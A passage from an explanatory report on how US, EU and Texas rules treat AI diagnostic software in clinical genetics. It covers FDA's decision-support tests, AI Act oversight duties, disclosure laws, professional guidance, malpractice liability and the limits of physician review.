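To meet the fourth test, FDA recommends that the maker explain in plain language who should use the software, for which patients, and with what input. The maker should also describe how it built and tested the software, so that physicians can judge whether the test patients resemble their own. The output should include a notice of any missing or unexpected data.

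FDA gives the example of a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but they don't tell physicians how those cases varied by site, ethnicity or breast density, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. FDA would treat that program as a device because a physician couldn't properly review its advice. By the same standard, the makers of a facial analysis program would need to report its accuracy by ancestry, which is what a physician with a Congolese patient most needs to know. But passing the fourth test wouldn't exempt Face2Gene, because software must pass all four.

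The fourth test applies to the software and doesn't require physicians to do the review, so a program could pass even if most of its users never opened the explanation.

### What FDA changed in January 2026

FDA's 2022 guidance drew criticism for adding conditions that arguably had no basis in the statute. The critics included the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January and made a minor correction on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They call it unusual for the agency to make such changes without first asking for public comment.

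The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. FDA still thinks such software fails the third test, but it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. A chart that FDA published with the 2022 guidance listed risk scores and disease probabilities as signs that software is a device. Under the new policy, FDA wouldn't enforce device requirements for a program that predicts heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test.

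The example most relevant to genetics is a program that reads a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and names one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. Suppose such a program reads Lena's clinic letter and returns only Angelman syndrome. Its maker will have decided how improbable an alternative must be for the program to omit it, and that is hard to judge for diseases with few recorded patients. A single answer also doesn't remind the paediatrician of other possible diseases. Still, the radiologists advised by GPT-4 gave its wrong top diagnosis more often when it came with four alternatives, so a list isn't clearly safer.

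### Device law and the AI Act in Europe

In the European Union, diagnostic software can fall under both the AI Act and device law, mainly *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017). Rule 11 of that regulation puts software that informs diagnostic decisions in at least class IIa, the second lowest of four risk classes, and in a higher class if those decisions could cause serious harm or death. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation must assess the product before its maker can sell it. Face2Gene would probably fall into one of these classes.

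Exomiser analyses data from a blood or saliva sample, so it more likely comes under the companion law on laboratory tests, Regulation 2017/746. That law puts human genetic tests in class C, the second highest of its four classes, and also requires an outside assessment. Both laws already apply, with transition periods for older products.

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it needs an outside assessment and is either a product under one of these device laws or a safety component of one. A commercial facial-analysis program would normally meet both conditions. Exomiser's status is less clear because hospitals that make and use their own devices face lighter rules, so a laboratory that runs its own version may not need an outside assessment. Lawyers could also dispute whether Exomiser is an AI system, since its final step is a formula with fixed weights.

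Article 14 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to stop the system, choose not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters because a resident who is formally allowed to reject a top match may not be free to do so in front of a supervisor who trusts the program.

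These duties don't yet apply to medical software. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them by a year for AI in medical devices because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Duty | Who must fulfil it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Meet device safety and performance rules | Manufacturer | Now |
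| Support staff in learning about AI | Developer and hospital | Since February 2025, relaxed in July 2026 |
| Design the system for human oversight (Article 14) | Developer | From 2 August 2028 |
| Assign competent people to oversee it (Article 26) | Hospital | From 2 August 2028 |

The July law also relaxed the training duty. Hospitals must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Even a stricter duty might have achieved little, since 20 hours of training didn't fully protect the physicians in Pakistan from planted errors.

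Some programs may never have to comply with Article 14. A type of system already on the market before August 2028 is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their developers and users must comply by August 2030. GestaltMatcher's developers can add a disease with one photograph and no retraining. If regulators don't count that as a significant change in design, the program could cover many new diseases and remain exempt.

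The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where device law already provides equal protection, so that it can limit the overlapping AI Act duties. The July law lets it limit Article 14 but not Article 26. A separate proposal from the European Commission (2025) would move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's list of products, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). Article 14 doesn't apply directly to products in that part, and any oversight duty has to come through the law for that type of product. The July law moved machinery there but left medical devices where they were.

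### A duty to review in Texas

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, passed in 2025, allows a practitioner to use AI for diagnosis only if the practitioner acts within the scope of their licence, no other law prohibits the use, and the practitioner follows the Texas Medical Board's standards when reviewing all records created with AI. The practitioner must also tell patients about the use of AI.

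The original Texas bill would have required practitioners to review all information obtained through the AI, but a House amendment narrowed this to a duty to review records. A draft letter of medical necessity from Face2Gene is clearly such a record. A shortlist that a physician reads and closes without saving may not be one, although it could have more influence on the diagnosis. According to the Texas Legislature's analysis, the review is meant to ensure that the data are accurate and properly managed, which sounds more like careful record-keeping than a second look at the diagnosis.

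Violations can lead to fines, and repeat offenders can lose their licence, according to TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*. But the Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* notes that the law doesn't specify how to inform patients. A second Texas law, House Bill 149, is more specific. Since 1 January 2026, it has required providers to disclose AI use clearly and conspicuously when they first provide care, with limited exceptions for emergencies, according to AGG's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*.

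Physicians can disclose only what they know about. Some respondents to the American survey of genetics professionals didn't realise at first that they were using AI. If the laboratory's report doesn't mention that it used Exomiser, Lena's paediatrician can't tell her parents that software ranked her genes. It also isn't obvious that the paediatrician has "used" AI in that case.

Disclosure may also help families because parents who know that a program suggested their child's syndrome from a photograph can ask whether anyone has tested for it. A general notice on a registration form is much less likely to prompt that question.

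### What the professional bodies have adopted

In its 2026 position on AI, the National Society of Genetic Counselors says that counsellors retain responsibility when they use AI tools (NSGC, 2026). They must disclose the use, check that information is accurate, validate clinical interpretations and ensure that care decisions are appropriate. The society also wants developers to validate tools rigorously in diverse populations and to report limitations and biases openly.

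The statement covers more than the Texas law, because validating an interpretation means checking whether its conclusion follows from the evidence, which reviewing a record may not involve. But the statement is short and doesn't explain how to validate an interpretation. A counsellor who uses a chatbot to summarise a VUS could verify every fact in the summary and still accept a conclusion that gives the evidence the wrong weight.

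The two main societies for medical geneticists don't appear to have issued comparable positions. As of February 2026, ACMG had dozens of documents in preparation, but none was about AI. The European Society of Human Genetics has recently published a recommendation on counselling and testing relatives (ESHG, 2026), but apparently nothing on AI. The ACMG/AMP criteria do limit how much a prediction program can contribute to a variant's classification, but no equivalent rule limits how much weight a physician can give a facial match when choosing a test.

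### Who may be liable

None of these rules settles who must compensate a patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis. Under well-established US malpractice law, the patient must show that the physician provided worse care than a reasonably competent colleague would have, and that this caused the harm. The same standard applies when software has made a suggestion.

Face2Gene suggested that Lena had Angelman syndrome, and her paediatrician was not negligent in ordering a methylation test on that basis. Telling Lena's parents that she had the syndrome without ordering the test would probably have been negligent, and blaming the software would be a poor defence.

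If Exomiser ranked *GAMT* first and the paediatrician ignored it, a court would ask whether a competent physician would have ordered the blood test, and whether earlier treatment would have improved Lena's outcome. The shortlist wouldn't prove negligence, since software often suggests the wrong gene. But it would make the paediatrician's decision harder to defend, because it would show that the paediatrician had seen the right answer and that a simple test could have confirmed it.

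Others may share the liability. A hospital is generally responsible for its employees' negligence, and a laboratory can be liable for a careless report. The software maker's liability is less settled. American courts have disagreed about whether software on its own counts as a product under product liability law. In most states, the maker of a prescription drug or device can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their physician. FDNA's instruction to validate every output might count as such a warning, but it is unclear whether courts would apply this rule to a diagnostic program.

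Europe has gone further with Directive 2024/2853, which expressly treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A patient won't have to prove that the maker was careless, but will still have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Courts can presume some of this when the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. A wrong top match isn't necessarily a defect, because if the maker says the program is right half the time, it may be working as described.

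*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) argues that the law protects physicians who follow standard care, so the legally safest course is to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. In genetics, physicians who did this would lose much of the benefit of an AI shortlist, which is to suggest rare diseases they don't know.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how 2,000 American adults judged a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI recommended standard care, accepting its advice reduced the physician's risk of being judged liable. When the AI recommended something unusual, rejecting it and giving standard care offered no similar protection. The participants judged treatment in a written scenario, so real juries may reach different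 verdicts about diagnosis. But the result suggests that physicians have legal reasons to worry about rejecting AI advice as well as following it. NSGC's *AI/ML in Genomics and Genetic Counseling Issue 7* lists liability for overriding AI among the emerging risks for health professionals.

### Whether a duty to review produces real scrutiny

Regulators have good reasons to rely on physicians. FDA expects physicians to combine a recommendation with other information they have about the patient, and in genetics that information often determines the diagnosis. Regulators also could not require a clinical trial for every disease, because some diseases have only a handful of known patients. A physician can examine the patient being diagnosed, and the state can revoke the physician's licence.

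Regulators also want hospitals to adopt AI faster. In January 2026, the US health department asked how it could speed up the use of AI in clinical care, and received nearly 500 responses, according to the National Law Review (2026). Relying on physicians' review lets developers release useful software sooner and at lower cost. It also lets them offer a program with a high error rate, as long as they tell physicians to check its output.

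Checking takes time, however. If a physician spent two minutes on each of Face2Gene's 30 suggestions, the review would take an hour per patient. FDA accepts that physicians can't properly review advice when they have to act urgently, and it denies the exemption to software for urgent decisions. But it judges urgency by the medical task, so choosing a genetic test rarely counts as urgent, even if the paediatrician has only five minutes left in the appointment.

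A physician with enough time may still lack the knowledge to find the error. FDA's fourth test concerns the basis for a recommendation, but checking DeepRare's facts and references would expose few of its errors. To catch the rest, a reviewer must know how often a feature occurs in each disease or think of a disease that isn't on the list, which is easiest for the specialists who need the software least.

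The rules are also written mainly to prevent over-reliance on AI. Article 14 protects the physician's power to override a suggestion, but neither it nor the Texas law requires the physician to give a reason. A physician who takes a few seconds to dismiss a correct suggestion of an unfamiliar syndrome may comply with both, and only a later malpractice claim would reveal the decision.

Review is more reliable when it doesn't depend on one person's vigilance. Boston Children's Hospital used two reviewers and laboratory confirmation, but none of the American or European rules on AI described here requires a second reviewer for a syndrome shortlist.

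The supply of capable reviewers could also shrink. NSGC's *AI/ML in Genomics and Genetic Counseling Issue 9* distinguishes deskilling, in which clinicians lose abilities, from "never-skilling", in which trainees don't develop them. A resident who always opens Face2Gene before examining a child may get good answers for years, but as a senior geneticist will still be legally expected to recognise when the program is wrong.
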